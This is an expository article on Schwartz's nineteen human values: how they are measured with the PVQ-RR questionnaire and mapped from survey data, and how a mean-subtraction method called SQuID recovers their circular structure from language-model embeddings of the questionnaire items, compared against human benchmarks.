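# Measuring Schwartz's human values in language model embeddings and checking them against survey data

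## What are Schwartz's values, and how do people's answers reveal their structure?

The theory of basic human values, from cross-cultural psychology, describes what people find important in life and how those concerns relate to one another. Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, set it out in 1992 with ten values. In 2012, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues divided the same range of values into nineteen in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*. The theory's central idea is that values form a circle, in which neighbouring values are compatible and opposite values conflict. Researchers have found roughly this pattern in questionnaire answers from people in dozens of countries.

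More recently, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, ran the wording of Schwartz's questionnaire through language models and recovered much of the circle from the text, without using anyone's answers. To judge that result, readers need to know how psychologists process people's ratings and derive the circle from them.

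### Nineteen values on a circle

In Schwartz's theory, a value is a broad goal that guides a person across many situations and matters more to some people than to others. For example, wanting to succeed both in sport and at work is a value, but wanting to win tomorrow's match is too narrow to count. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) derives the values from three requirements of human survival: the needs of the body, the need to coordinate with other people, and the needs of groups to survive and do well. Because everyone faces these requirements, Schwartz expects people in every culture to recognise the values.

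Before Schwartz, Gordon Allport and Philip Vernon proposed six types of values in 1931, and Milton Rokeach proposed 36 values in 1973. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, regard such lists as more or less arbitrary. They consider Schwartz's approach new because it includes rules for how the values relate to each other. The table below gives the nineteen values of the refined theory under their four higher-order groups. The values are arranged in a circle, so the last row is next to the first.

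| Place on the circle | Values and the goals they express |
|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence–caring (the welfare of one's own group); benevolence–dependability (being someone the group can trust); universalism–concern (justice and equality for everyone); universalism–nature (protecting the environment); universalism–tolerance (accepting people unlike oneself) |
| Border | Humility (seeing how little one counts in the larger picture) |
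| Conservation | Conformity–interpersonal (not upsetting others); conformity–rules (obeying laws and obligations); tradition (keeping up cultural, family or religious customs); security–societal (a stable society); security–personal (safe surroundings) |
| Border | Face (protecting one's public image) |
| Self-enhancement | Power–resources (control of wealth and material things); power–dominance (control of people); achievement (success by society's standards) |
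| Border | Hedonism (pleasure) |
| Openness to change | Stimulation (excitement and novelty); self-direction–action (freedom to act as one chooses); self-direction–thought (freedom to form one's own ideas) |

Two values conflict when acting on one tends to get in the way of the other. Someone who leaves a steady job to travel serves stimulation but gives up security, and the same decision may well serve hedonism too. Openness to change therefore lies opposite conservation, and self-enhancement lies opposite self-transcendence. In a post for general readers, Schwartz (2022) says that people almost everywhere experience conflicts between power and universalism and between tradition and hedonism. A person can still care about both values in such a pair, but because the conflict is over what a single action can serve, they will have to trade the two off or act on them on different occasions.

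Schwartz also treats the circle as a continuum, in which each motive blends into the next like colours on a colour wheel. The boundaries between values are therefore partly a matter of convenience, and researchers have divided the circle into as few as two broad values and as many as nineteen narrow ones. Schwartz and Cieciuch state explicitly that the theory fixes the order of the values but not the spacing between them, so the exact spacing on a map of the values cannot confirm the theory.

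### The questionnaire

The Revised Portrait Value Questionnaire (PVQ-RR) measures all nineteen values. Its 57 items are short statements, each describing something that matters to another person. For example, "It is important to her to have a good time" measures hedonism, "It is important to her never to annoy anyone" measures conformity, and "It is important to her to care for nature" measures universalism–nature. Men read a version about men, and women read a version about women.

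For each item, respondents rate how much the person described is like them, from 1 ("not like me at all") through "not like me", "a little like me", "moderately like me" and "like me" to 6 ("very much like me"). Four labels express some likeness and two express unlikeness. Schwartz and Cieciuch say the scale is unbalanced because people tend to think it socially desirable to find values important. Most answers fall on the positive side, so the scale needs finer steps there.

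Schwartz's first questionnaire asked people to rate abstract terms such as "equality" or "wealth" as guiding principles in their lives. It worked less well with adolescents and people with less education. The later portraits ask about values indirectly and never use the word "value". They also have respondents compare the person described with themselves, not themselves with that person, which should keep their attention on the one goal in the sentence rather than on other parts of their own character that stand out to them.

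Three items measure each value, and a respondent's score for that value is the average of the three ratings. A completed questionnaire of 57 ratings becomes nineteen scores.

### From ratings to a map

One person's nineteen numbers contain no circle. The circle appears when many people answer and a researcher looks at which scores rise and fall together. Suppose five people have these invented scores on three values:

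| | Stimulation | Hedonism | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Person B | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Person C | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Person D | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Person E | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The usual measure of rising and falling together is the correlation, a number between −1 and 1. To compute it for two columns, subtract from each column its own mean across people, multiply the paired deviations, and add up the products. Then divide by the square root of the product of the two columns' sums of squared deviations:

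r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Every column has a mean of 4. The deviations for stimulation are 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 and those for hedonism are 1, 2, 0, −1, −2. Their products add up to 9 and both sums of squares are 10, so the correlation is 9/10 = 0.9. The same arithmetic gives −0.9 for stimulation and security, and −0.8 for hedonism and security. People in this small group who like excitement also like pleasure, and they care less about safety.

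The next step turns each correlation r into a distance, using a simple rule such as 1 − r, so that a high correlation becomes a short distance. Stimulation and hedonism then lie 0.1 apart, stimulation and security 1.9, and hedonism and security 1.8. Placing stimulation at 0, hedonism at 0.1 and security at 1.9 on a line reproduces these distances exactly.

A line is not enough to represent other conflicts as well. Suppose power and universalism are each uncorrelated with stimulation and security, but have a strongly negative correlation with each other. Both would have to sit near the middle of the line, close together, when they should be far apart. A second dimension solves this by placing power on one side of the line and universalism on the other. The four points then form a cross, and values that share something with two neighbouring arms fill the gaps between them, so a table of correlations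 can produce a circle.

Nineteen values form 171 pairs, and no flat map will reproduce all 171 distances exactly. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) looks for the best compromise. A program starts from some arrangement of points and moves them until the distances on the map match the distances in the data as closely as it can. The remaining mismatch is called Stress. In the ordinal version, which is common in research on values, only the ranking of the distances has to match. Rotating or flipping an MDS map doesn't change the distances, so anyone comparing two maps has to align them first.

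### Correcting for how people use the scale

People differ in how they use a rating scale. Some find nearly every portrait at least "like me", others hand out high ratings sparingly, and this habit can hide a conflict between values. Four more invented people show how:

| | Stimulation | Security | Mean of all 57 ratings | Stimulation minus mean | Security minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person F | 6 | 4 | 5 | +1 | −1 |
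| Person G | 4 | 2 | 3 | +1 | −1 |
| Person H | 4 | 6 | 5 | −1 | +1 |
| Person I | 2 | 4 | 3 | −1 | +1 |

Stimulation and security have a correlation of zero in the raw scores, even though each of the four people rates one of these values above their own average and the other below it. When we subtract each person's mean rating over all 57 items, the correlation becomes −1. Psychologists call this correction within-person centring. The correlation formula also subtracts a mean, but it uses each value's mean across people.

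Schwartz recommends centring scores when relating values to behaviour, attitudes and other outside variables. *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* (Borg and Bardi, 2016) quotes his reason, which is that behaviour and attitudes follow from trade-offs between values, so a value's importance relative to the person's other values is what counts. The paper also reports that Schwartz advised using raw scores for MDS in 2009. The scoring manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data (instructions for the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire)* (2016), likewise separates the analyses that call for centring from those that do not.

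Centring the ratings makes a large difference to correlations with other traits. Borg and Bardi cite a meta-analysis in which power correlates at −0.57 with agreeableness when researchers use centred ratings, and at −0.25 when they use raw ones. Centring has a milder effect on the map. Raw and centred ratings both fit acceptably into two dimensions, but the centred ones yield a rounder circle and lower Stress.

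Borg and Bardi argue that a person's mean rating may reflect more than a habit of answering, because someone who rates many values highly may really be more guided by values than someone who rates them all low. If so, correcting for the mean discards information. Rudnev (2021), in *Caveats of non-ipsatization of basic values*, defends ipsatization, a wider term for corrections of this type, and reports a simulation in which within-person centring could bring value scores closer to the truth. The disagreement is about what the mean rating measures, and ratings alone are unlikely to settle it.

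Centring also makes some negative correlations unavoidable, whatever people's motives. Each value has three items, so a person's mean over the 57 items equals the mean of their nineteen value scores, and after centring those scores add up to zero. If one goes up, others must go down. The effect is small on average. If the nineteen values are equally variable, the mean correlation between different values is −1/18, or about −0.06, so strong oppositions between particular values need another explanation.

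### The benchmark from 49 cultural groups

The standard human data for the PVQ-RR come from Schwartz and Cieciuch, who pooled answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. Participants filled in 32 language versions between 2017 and 2020. Local researchers recruited the samples, mostly by convenience, and sample sizes ranged from 226 people in Romania to 6,867 in the United States. These samples are poorly suited to describing nations, but they are rather good for testing whether one structure holds up under varied conditions, because the differences between them make a shared structure harder to find.

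An early check on any questionnaire is whether the items meant for one value actually go together. Cronbach's alpha measures this. For k items it is

α = k/(k − 1) · (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the summed score)

Alpha is 0 when the three items of a value are uncorrelated, because the variance of their sum then equals the sum of their variances, and it is 1 when each person gives the same answer to all three. Across the nineteen values, Schwartz and Cieciuch found a mean alpha of 0.70, which is respectable for three-item scales. Fifteen values passed their threshold of 0.60 in at least 41 of the 49 groups. Self-direction–thought passed in 35 groups, achievement in 27 and security–personal in 16.

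Humility passed in only four, with a mean alpha of 0.47. Schwartz and Cieciuch suspect that three similar sentences cannot capture a value that borders on both conservation and self-transcendence, and they suggest that researchers may have to accept its low reliability. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* (Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio, 2018) also reports humility as the least reliable of the nineteen values, at 0.59, and universalism–nature as the most reliable, at 0.87.

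For the self-enhancement values, a statistical model that keeps achievement and the two power values separate fitted well in only 22 of the 49 groups before Schwartz and Cieciuch adjusted it. The wording of the items affected how people answered, because two of a value's three items were often closer in meaning to each other than to the third. For example, having ambitions and being successful are more similar to each other than either is to having others recognise one's achievements.

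Schwartz and Cieciuch pooled the correlations, giving each group equal weight, and mapped them by MDS. All nineteen values appeared around the circle in exactly the order the theory predicts. Nineteen points can be arranged on a circle in about three million billion ways, not counting rotations and reflections, so the match is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, the prediction was not blind, because Schwartz had revised both the theory and the questionnaire over several rounds of earlier data.

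The map departs from an even circle in a few places. The values cluster within their higher-order groups, and face and humility fill otherwise wide gaps on either side of conservation. Tradition lies slightly outside the ring. Security–societal lies somewhat inside it, because its correlations with the universalism values are more positive than would be expected from its position. Schwartz and Cieciuch attribute these correlations to a shared concern for the wider society.

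A map that pools all groups could show the circle even if some groups' answers don't fit it. Schwartz and Cieciuch therefore drew a separate map for each group, rotated it to fit the pooled map, and compared the two with a congruence coefficient, which is near 1 when matching coordinates agree. They took coefficients above 0.90 to mean that the maps agreed and coefficients below 0.85 to mean that they clearly did not.

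All 49 groups passed on the first dimension, which separates personally focused values from socially focused ones, and their mean congruence was 0.964. On the second, which separates growth from self-protection, 40 groups passed and the mean was 0.930. Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines fell below 0.85. Congruence on this second dimension tended to be higher in more developed societies, correlating at 0.48 with the Human Development Index. The test slightly favours agreement because every group had contributed to the pooled map, and because Schwartz and Cieciuch started the MDS program from an evenly spaced circle where it would not run. But one group in 49 contributes little to the map, and newer data are consistent with these results. In *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave the questionnaire to 9,590 people in China and found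 that it measured all nineteen values consistently.

Schwartz and Cieciuch published the pooled correlation matrix behind their map, computed from centred scores, in an online supplement. They state in their notes that they used mean-centred values for the MDS analyses and raw values for all others, and the map's caption is consistent with this. Pellert and colleagues compare language models with a human map computed from this matrix and with human alphas from the same supplement. Each person's mean rating has therefore been removed from the data behind the human map, but not from the data behind the human alphas.

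### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands of them, that a language model uses to represent a piece of text. Training adjusts the model so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Individual numbers usually have no identifiable meaning, so the information comes from comparing whole lists. For example, the embedding of "It is important to her to have a good time" should be closer to that of a sentence about enjoying life's pleasures than to that of a sentence about obeying the law.

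The usual measure for that comparison is cosine similarity. If each list is drawn as an arrow from a common starting point, cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the arrows. It is 1 when the arrows point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It equals the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), that is 24 / (5 · 5), or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), it is 0. Correlation is the cosine similarity of two lists after each has had its own mean subtracted.

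Embeddings can therefore take the place of survey ratings in the analysis. Each survey item has a list of ratings, one per respondent, and Pellert and colleagues treat the list of numbers in the item's embedding as the same kind of object. They subtract the average embedding of all items from each one, then follow the same steps as for ratings: they average the three items for each value, correlate the nineteen results and map them by MDS. They offer the parallel between embedding elements and respondents as a working hypothesis.

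### Structure and priorities

Researchers can use the questionnaire to study both value structure, the pattern of similarity and conflict among values described so far, and value priorities, how important each value is to a given person or group. They infer structure from correlations between value scores across many people. For priorities, they use the scores themselves, usually after subtracting each person's average rating (within-person centring), so that a positive number marks a value the person rates above their own average.

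A group's average priorities and the correlations between its values don't determine each other. If everyone in the first table of invented scores rated security one point lower, security would drop from level with the other two values to last place in the group's average priorities. Every correlation would stay the same, and so would the map, because the correlation formula subtracts each column's mean, which removes the change. One person's completed questionnaire is enough to rank nineteen values, but it yields no correlations across people.

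Across the 49 groups, Schwartz and Cieciuch found that the two benevolence values had the highest median centred scores, at 0.79 and 0.73, followed by self-direction. Tradition scored much lower, at −0.72, and the two power values scored lowest, at −1.33 and −1.40. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012), which draws on findings from 82 countries, describes a similar order in the averages of most societies but substantial differences between individuals. Comparing the size of those averages between countries is riskier, because Schwartz and Cieciuch could not establish that equal scores mean equal importance in different groups. They decline to publish norms for that reason.

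## How are value dimensions extracted from the text of the items?

Pellert and colleagues turn the 57 sentences of the PVQ-RR into a 19-by-19 table of correlations, the same kind of table that Schwartz and Cieciuch computed from people's ratings. Most of the arithmetic is the same as what psychologists already do with ratings. The one unusual step is a subtraction called Survey and Questionnaire Item Embeddings Differentials (SQuID), which heavily affects what the final correlations mean.

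### From 57 sentences to nineteen values

An embedding model first converts each item into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Pellert and colleagues embedded both the male and the female wording of every item and averaged the two embeddings to reduce possible gender bias. Some embedding models also accept a prompt, which is additional text that gives the item context. For those models, the researchers used the questionnaire's own instructions to respondents word for word, including the line about putting an X in a box. The embeddings have none of the random variation that researchers have to average out of a chatbot's answers. Embedding all 57 items took less than twenty minutes on a laptop from 2018.

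The next step is SQuID. Write yᵢ for the embedding of item i and ȳ for the average of all 57 embeddings, which Pellert and colleagues call the "questionnaire embedding". Each item then becomes

zᵢ = yᵢ − ȳ, with ȳ = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y₅₇) / 57

They then average the three items of each value, which leaves nineteen lists, and correlate every list with every other. Averaging first and then subtracting the mean of the nineteen results gives the same numbers, because every value has exactly three items.

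Subtracting ȳ also removes any shift common to all the embeddings. Averaging the "him" and "her" wordings therefore matters only if the pronoun affects some items more than others, for instance if a model associates caring with women. Likewise, the prompt can change the result only if it affects some items differently from others.

Pellert and colleagues group the items using Schwartz's scoring key, which lists the three items that measure each value, such as hedonism or power–dominance. They apply the key to embeddings just as a psychologist applies it to ratings. The number of values and the grouping of items are therefore inputs to the procedure, not findings. With a shuffled key, the same arithmetic would average unrelated sentences and still produce a complete 19-by-19 table. Their title slightly overstates the result when it says that embeddings "recover value dimensions", because the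 dimensions come from the key. The embeddings do provide information about how similar the three items for each value are and how the nineteen averages relate to each other.

Grouping the items without a scoring key is harder. Yanitski and Westbury (2026), in *semanticfa*, tried this with a personality questionnaire of 50 items, ten for each of the "Big Five" traits (extraversion, neuroticism, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness). They ran a factor analysis, which looks for clusters of items, on the similarities between the items' embeddings. Of the five rules for choosing the number of clusters, two gave five clusters, two gave six and one gave two. They settled on five clusters, of which three corresponded mainly to one trait each and two mixed extraversion with agreeableness. One of the mixed clusters consisted of ten items that all describe the absence of something, such as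 "I don't talk a lot" and "I am not interested in abstract ideas". These items come from four different traits and seem to have clustered because of their negative phrasing. A scoring key prevents such phrasing from affecting how the items are grouped, but it can still affect the similarities between their embeddings.

### The five embedding models

New embedding models appear so often that Pellert and colleagues did not try to survey them all. They chose representatives of several kinds, guided by the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). This public ranking includes tests of how closely the similarity a model assigns to two texts matches their similarity in meaning.

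| Model | Parameters | Survey instructions as prompt | Reason for choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linq-Embed-Mistral | 7.11 billion | Yes | Best open model on the benchmark's similarity tests at the time |
| gemini-embedding-exp-03-07 | Undisclosed | No | Best closed model on the benchmark at the time |
| jina-embeddings-v3 | 572 million | No | Small, with strong results for its size |
| KaLM-embedding-multilingual-mini-instruct-v1.5 | 494 million | Yes | Small, with strong results for its size |
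| mpnet-personality | 109 million | No | Specialised in personality questionnaires |

Dirk Wulff and Rui Mata trained the last model, mpnet-personality, on 200,000 pairs of questionnaire items and the correlations between people's answers to them. A good result from this model would therefore be weaker evidence of what the wording alone contains. The other four are general-purpose models, and the main results of Pellert and colleagues come from the largest open one, Linq-Embed-Mistral.

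### Why opposites come out similar

In Schwartz's circle, opposing values should correlate negatively, but raw embeddings rarely produce negative correlations. Hommel and Arslan (2025), in *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales*, give an example from a widely used embedding model. "I am the life of the party" has a cosine similarity of 0.32 with "I make friends easily", which is close to it in meaning, and 0.35 with "I keep in the background", which is close to its opposite.

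Hommel and Arslan attribute this to other information in the embedding. Besides a sentence's claim, the embedding reflects abstract features of language that most sentences share, which raises all similarities. Smaller overlaps in wording also raise similarities. In the same model, "I often feel blue" is nearly as close to "I often forget to put things back in their proper place" (0.26) as to "I feel that my life lacks direction" (0.28). The first and third sentences measure depression, but the first and second share the word "often". The portraits of the PVQ-RR are an extreme case, since nearly identical openings such as "It is important to her to" recur throughout the questionnaire.

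Newer models have the same difficulty. Yanitski and Westbury embedded their 50 personality items with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a much larger model than the one in the party example, and all 1,225 pairs had positive cosine similarities, from 0.39 to 0.94. Many personality questionnaires contain reverse-keyed items, where agreement indicates less of the trait, as with "I don't talk a lot" for extraversion. The mean similarity was 0.71 for two items that measure the same trait in the same direction, 0.58 for an item and a reverse-keyed item of the same trait, and 0.57 for two items from different traits.

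There are two separate problems with these numbers. First, the whole scale sits too high, so unrelated sentences score 0.57 when one would expect a score near zero. Second, opposites do not score lower than unrelated sentences. People's answers do separate opposites from unrelated items. Across 874,434 respondents, the correlation between an item and a reverse-keyed item of the same trait averaged −0.34, and between items of different traits 0.02. SQuID deals with the first problem, but whether it helps with the second depends on the items.

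### A small example

Suppose a questionnaire has four items whose embeddings contain only three numbers:

| Item | Embedding | After subtracting the average item |
|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| B | (5, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| C | (5, −1, 0) | (0, −1, 0) |
| D | (5, 0, −1) | (0, 0, −1) |

The first number represents what the sentences share, and the other two represent what distinguishes them. Each arrow has a squared length of 26. Multiplying A and B number by number and adding the products gives 25, so their cosine is 25/26, or 0.96. For A and C, the sum is 24 and the cosine is 0.92. All six pairs lie between these two values, so anyone looking at the raw similarities would conclude that the four items mean much the same.

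The average of the four embeddings is (5, 0, 0). Subtracting it removes the part they share and leaves the vectors in the right-hand column, which form a cross. A and C now point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1, and A and B are at right angles, with a cosine of 0.

If we remove C and D from the questionnaire, the average of A and B is (5, 0.5, 0.5). Subtracting it gives (0, 0.5, −0.5) for A and (0, −0.5, 0.5) for B, and their cosine is −1. A and B were unrelated in the longer questionnaire and are now perfect opposites, although their original embeddings haven't changed. If we remove only D, their cosine is −0.32.

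After SQuID, the similarity between two items depends on the other items in the set. A questionnaire with only conservation items would make some of them appear opposed, though Schwartz places them all in the same part of the circle. The PVQ-RR is a good set because its items cover the whole circle, so their average should lie near the middle. It won't be exactly in the middle, because ten of the nineteen values belong to self-transcendence and conservation and only six to self-enhancement and openness to change, which pulls the average towards the larger groups. A researcher who added a dozen items about religion, or who used Schwartz's older list of ten values, would get somewhat different correlations between the same sentences.

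### What the subtraction leaves unchanged

In the small example, subtracting the average turned a narrow band of high similarities into a wide range from −1 to 0. It did not change their order. A and C were the least similar pair before and remained so afterwards. This holds whenever all items have embeddings of the same length and are equally similar to the average. Scale the embeddings to length 1, and let c be the raw cosine of two items and m the squared length of the average embedding. Their cosine after the subtraction is then

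(c − m) / (1 − m)

In the example, m is 25/26, so the formula turns a similarity of 25/26 into 0 and one of 24/26 into −1. The formula shifts and stretches the similarities but keeps their order, so an opposite that starts out more similar than a compatible item, as with the party-goer, stays more similar.

Real items differ in how similar they are to the average. A plainly worded item may resemble the rest of the questionnaire more than an item with unusual vocabulary does. The subtraction lowers the plain item's similarities more, which can change how pairs of items rank by similarity. This is useful because an item's general resemblance to all the others is little guide to which value it expresses.

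Pellert and colleagues map the values with ordinal MDS, which uses only the ranking of the distances. They say strengthening the negative correlations was especially important because MDS preserves distances. But shifting and stretching the similarities among the nineteen values would not change an ordinal map, even if it made some of them negative. SQuID can therefore affect the map only by reordering the similarities. The size of that effect is unknown because they draw maps only from SQuID-treated embeddings.

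### Why negative correlations have to appear

The appearance of negative values after SQuID is not a finding about the items, because the subtraction guarantees them. The embeddings zᵢ are deviations from their own average, so they add up to zero. The squared length of their sum is therefore zero as well, and multiplying it out gives, for n items,

0 = (sum of the n squared lengths) + (sum of the products zᵢ · zⱼ over all pairs i ≠ j)

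The squared lengths are positive, so the products must add up to a negative number. If all the zᵢ have the same length L and their mean cosine is r̄, the equation becomes

0 = nL² + n(n − 1)L² r̄, and so r̄ = −1/(n − 1)

The four-item example has two pairs at −1 and four at 0, so the mean is −1/3, which matches the formula. With two items the mean is −1, which is why A and B had to become opposites when they were the only items. The same argument applies to correlations, with variances in place of squared lengths. The mean correlation among the 57 items of the PVQ-RR is therefore −1/56, or about −0.02. The nineteen value averages also add up to zero, so their mean correlation is −1/18, or about −0.06. Within-person centring produces the same mean correlation in people's value scores.

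Even when the item vectors differ in length, every item has a negative similarity with at least one other item after SQuID, unless it coincides with the average. This is because the vectors add up to zero, so the other items sum to −zᵢ, and the dot product of zᵢ with that sum is minus its own squared length. Each value likewise has a negative similarity with at least one other value, and the same would be true for any 57 sentences, whatever their topic. The text determines which values oppose each other and how strongly. If the nineteen value averages were unrelated, all their correlations would be close to −0.06, so correlations far below that are informative, as is their arrangement.

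This affects one of the paper's tests. To see whether SQuID works beyond values, Pellert and colleagues applied it to three personality questionnaires and measured the range of correlations between items, from lowest to highest. They treat a wider range as a sign that the embeddings capture opposition. For one questionnaire, the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), SQuID increased the range from 0.14 to 1.19 with the KaLM model and from 0.23 to 0.92 with Linq-Embed-Mistral. The average increase across the five models was 261.5% for the IPIP, 207.2% for the second questionnaire and 147.9% for the third.

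Gains of this kind mostly measure how much the raw embeddings had in common. In the four-item example, the range grows from 1/26 to 1, a gain of 2,500%, only because the shared first number was large. Replacing the other two numbers with noise would also widen the range. Consistent with this, mpnet-personality, which already had a raw range of 0.82 on the IPIP, gained only 21%. The ranges after treatment are more informative than the gains, because unrelated lists of several hundred or several thousand numbers would hardly correlate at all. But a wide range still doesn't show that the right pairs are at its low end.

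### Coordinates in the place of people

Pellert and colleagues trace the idea of SQuID to arithmetic with word embeddings, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a result near "queen", and to later work that represented online communities in a similar way. SQuID is the same operation as within-person centring in survey research. If the data are in a table with one row per item, both methods subtract from every number the mean of its column, taken over all 57 items. Each column is a person in survey data and a coordinate, meaning one position in the list of numbers, in embeddings.

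In both cases the correlation formula then subtracts a second mean, that of each row, but for embeddings this makes almost no difference. When Yanitski and Westbury compared correlations with cosines for their 50 untreated items, no pair differed by more than 0.001. (With only three coordinates it would matter, which is why the small example uses cosines.)

Schwartz and Cieciuch centred people's ratings before computing the pooled correlations, so the human and embedding tables have gone through the same treatment. This makes the comparison between them fairer. Both tables have the same small negative mean built in, so that mean doesn't count in favour of either.

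The arithmetic is the same for people and coordinates, but the mean of a single coordinate, such as coordinate 812, has no interpretation. A person's mean rating does have one, even if psychologists disagree about what it is. Taken together, the coordinate means describe what the 57 sentences have in common, such as their grammar, their repeated opening and their focus on what matters to someone.

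The coordinates of an embedding depend on the choice of axes. Rotating the axes replaces each coordinate with a mixture of the original ones but leaves every cosine between items unchanged, so an entirely new set of "raters" gives the same result. Survey respondents could also be mixed in a way that preserves the cosines, but the mixtures would no longer be individual respondents.

The 4,096 numbers in an embedding are also the complete set, not a sample from a larger one. The people in the human data stand for a larger population, and a different sample of them would have given slightly different correlations, by an amount that statisticians can estimate. As Yanitski and Westbury point out, a similarity matrix from embeddings has no sample size, which rules out many of the usual tests of how well a model fits. Treating the coordinates as 4,096 independent raters would give far too much confidence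 in the result.

Finally, the subtraction changes embeddings much more than it changes ratings. People's answers to the 50 personality items showed clear negative correlations without any correction for their mean ratings, so the correction adjusts a pattern that is already largely visible. The raw embeddings of the same items showed no negative correlations. The shared part dominates in embeddings. In Yanitski and Westbury's data, a single component accounts for 59% of the total variation in the similarity matrix.

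### Other ways to obtain a negative sign

Researchers working on personality questionnaires had already encountered missing negative similarities and found several workarounds, most of them designed for reverse-keyed items. The PVQ-RR has no such items, since it scores each value as the plain average of three ratings, and its oppositions are between values. Some of these workarounds would therefore do little to recover Schwartz's circle.

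Guenole, D'Urso and colleagues (2024), in *Pseudo Factor Analysis of Language Embedding Similarity Matrices*, factor-analysed similarities between embeddings as if they were correlations. In this line of work, they multiplied the embeddings of reverse-keyed items by −1, by analogy with reverse-scoring, where a researcher turns a rating of 1 into 5 and 5 into 1. The analogy is weak because reverse-scoring relies on a negative correlation. "I don't talk a lot" and "I am the life of the party" correlate negatively in people's answers, so reversing one makes the correlation positive. But the Qwen3 embeddings of these two sentences already have a positive cosine of 0.63, and flipping one makes it −0.63. The flip also makes the item's similarity with every unflipped item negative, whatever the subject, because all those similarities were positive too. According to Yanitski and Westbury, flipping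 helped Guenole and colleagues recover the expected factors in one large personality inventory but made recovery worse in another.

According to Pellert and colleagues, Wulff and Mata measured how related two items are by the absolute value of their correlation, so strong agreement and strong opposition count the same. They also deleted the "I" at the start of items to remove one source of shared wording. Ignoring the sign is reasonable for finding questionnaires that overlap in content, and embeddings do seem to behave more like a measure of relatedness. In Yanitski and Westbury's data, the similarities correlated at 0.53 with the absolute values of the human correlations and at 0.46 with the signed ones. But ignoring the sign would not work for a map of values, because opposing values such as stimulation and security would count as closely related and end up side by side.

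Hommel and Arslan trained the model to give contradictory sentences negative similarities. They took about 570,000 pairs of sentences that people had labelled as contradicting each other, following from each other or neither. They computed each pair's similarity with an existing embedding model and made the number negative if the pair was labelled a contradiction. For example, the similarity between "The moon is shining" and "it is a sunny day" went from 0.46 to −0.46. They trained the model to reproduce these numbers, then trained it further on survey data, using 74,339 pairs of items and the correlations between people's answers. In a preregistered study with new items, the model's predictions correlated at 0.59 with the observed correlations between items and at 0.84 with those between whole scales.

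The retrained model still overestimated how many item pairs were positively correlated, predicting 67% when the figure in the data was 59%. Its training on survey answers is a more serious drawback for a study of Schwartz's values, because once a model has learned from people's answers, its agreement with other people's answers no longer shows what the wording of the items contains. SQuID needs no training and works on the output of any embedding model.

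A cross-encoder compares items without using embeddings. It takes two sentences as one input and estimates the probabilities that the first implies the second and that the first contradicts it. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives a similarity between −1 and 1. The cross-encoder that Yanitski and Westbury used scores "I am the life of the party" and "I don't talk a lot" at −1.00, whereas every method based on their raw embeddings starts from a positive number.

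This probably would not carry over to values. "It is important to her to have a good time" and "It is important to her never to annoy anyone" do not contradict each other, and both are true of many people. In Schwartz's theory, two values conflict when a single action cannot easily serve both, so a method that detects logical contradiction could well score most opposing values as neutral. The same doubt applies to the first stage of Hommel and Arslan's training. Another, practical obstacle is that a cross-encoder produces no list of numbers for a single item, so there is nothing to average over the three items of a value.

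### The corrections compared on the same items

Yanitski and Westbury ran several of these methods on their 50 personality items and compared the results with the answers of 874,434 people who had chosen to take the questionnaire online. For each method, they correlated the similarities between the 1,225 pairs of items with the correlations between the same pairs in the human data. They did this twice, once with the original answers and once with the answers to the 18 reverse-keyed items reversed.

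| Method | What it needs besides the item embeddings | Agreement with raw answers | Agreement with reverse-scored answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosines | Nothing | 0.456 | 0.434 |
| SQuID | Nothing | 0.490 | 0.567 |
| Flipping reverse-keyed items | The scoring key | 0.444 | 0.137 |
| Cross-encoder | A separate model trained on contradictions (no embeddings) | 0.561 | 0.063 |

Every method except flipping should be compared with the raw answers, because only flipping uses the scoring key. On the raw answers, the cross-encoder did best and SQuID came second, slightly ahead of raw cosines. Flipping didn't improve results on the raw answers and did badly on the reverse-scored ones, where it should have had an advantage.

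The differences between methods are small compared with the uncertainty. When Yanitski and Westbury resampled the 50 items, the agreement for uncorrected similarities had a 95% interval of 0.34 to 0.58, and they did not test any of the differences between methods. The comparison also covers only one questionnaire and one embedding model. Their version of SQuID computes cosines after the subtraction, while the original computes correlations, but this should make little difference with 4,096 coordinates.

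Still, SQuID's gain is modest, roughly as one would expect from the algebra. Shifting or stretching the similarities does not change a correlation, so if subtracting the average item had done only that, the agreement would have stayed at 0.456. It rose to 0.490 entirely because the subtraction also corrects for items that resemble everything. The similarities ranged from 0.39 to 0.94 before the subtraction and from −0.27 to 0.83 after it, but most of that change does not affect the match with people's answers.

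The last column uses reverse-scored answers, in which an item and its opposite correlate positively, so a method scores higher there if it keeps the two together. SQuID agrees better with these answers (0.567) than with the raw ones (0.490). It seems to have helped the embeddings capture which items concern the same trait more than which way an item points. Pellert and colleagues acknowledge that questionnaires with reverse-keyed items need further work. They suggest averaging the regular and reversed items separately and subtracting each average from its own group. That might stop negatively phrased items from clustering together, but it would not by itself make an item and its opposite correlate negatively.

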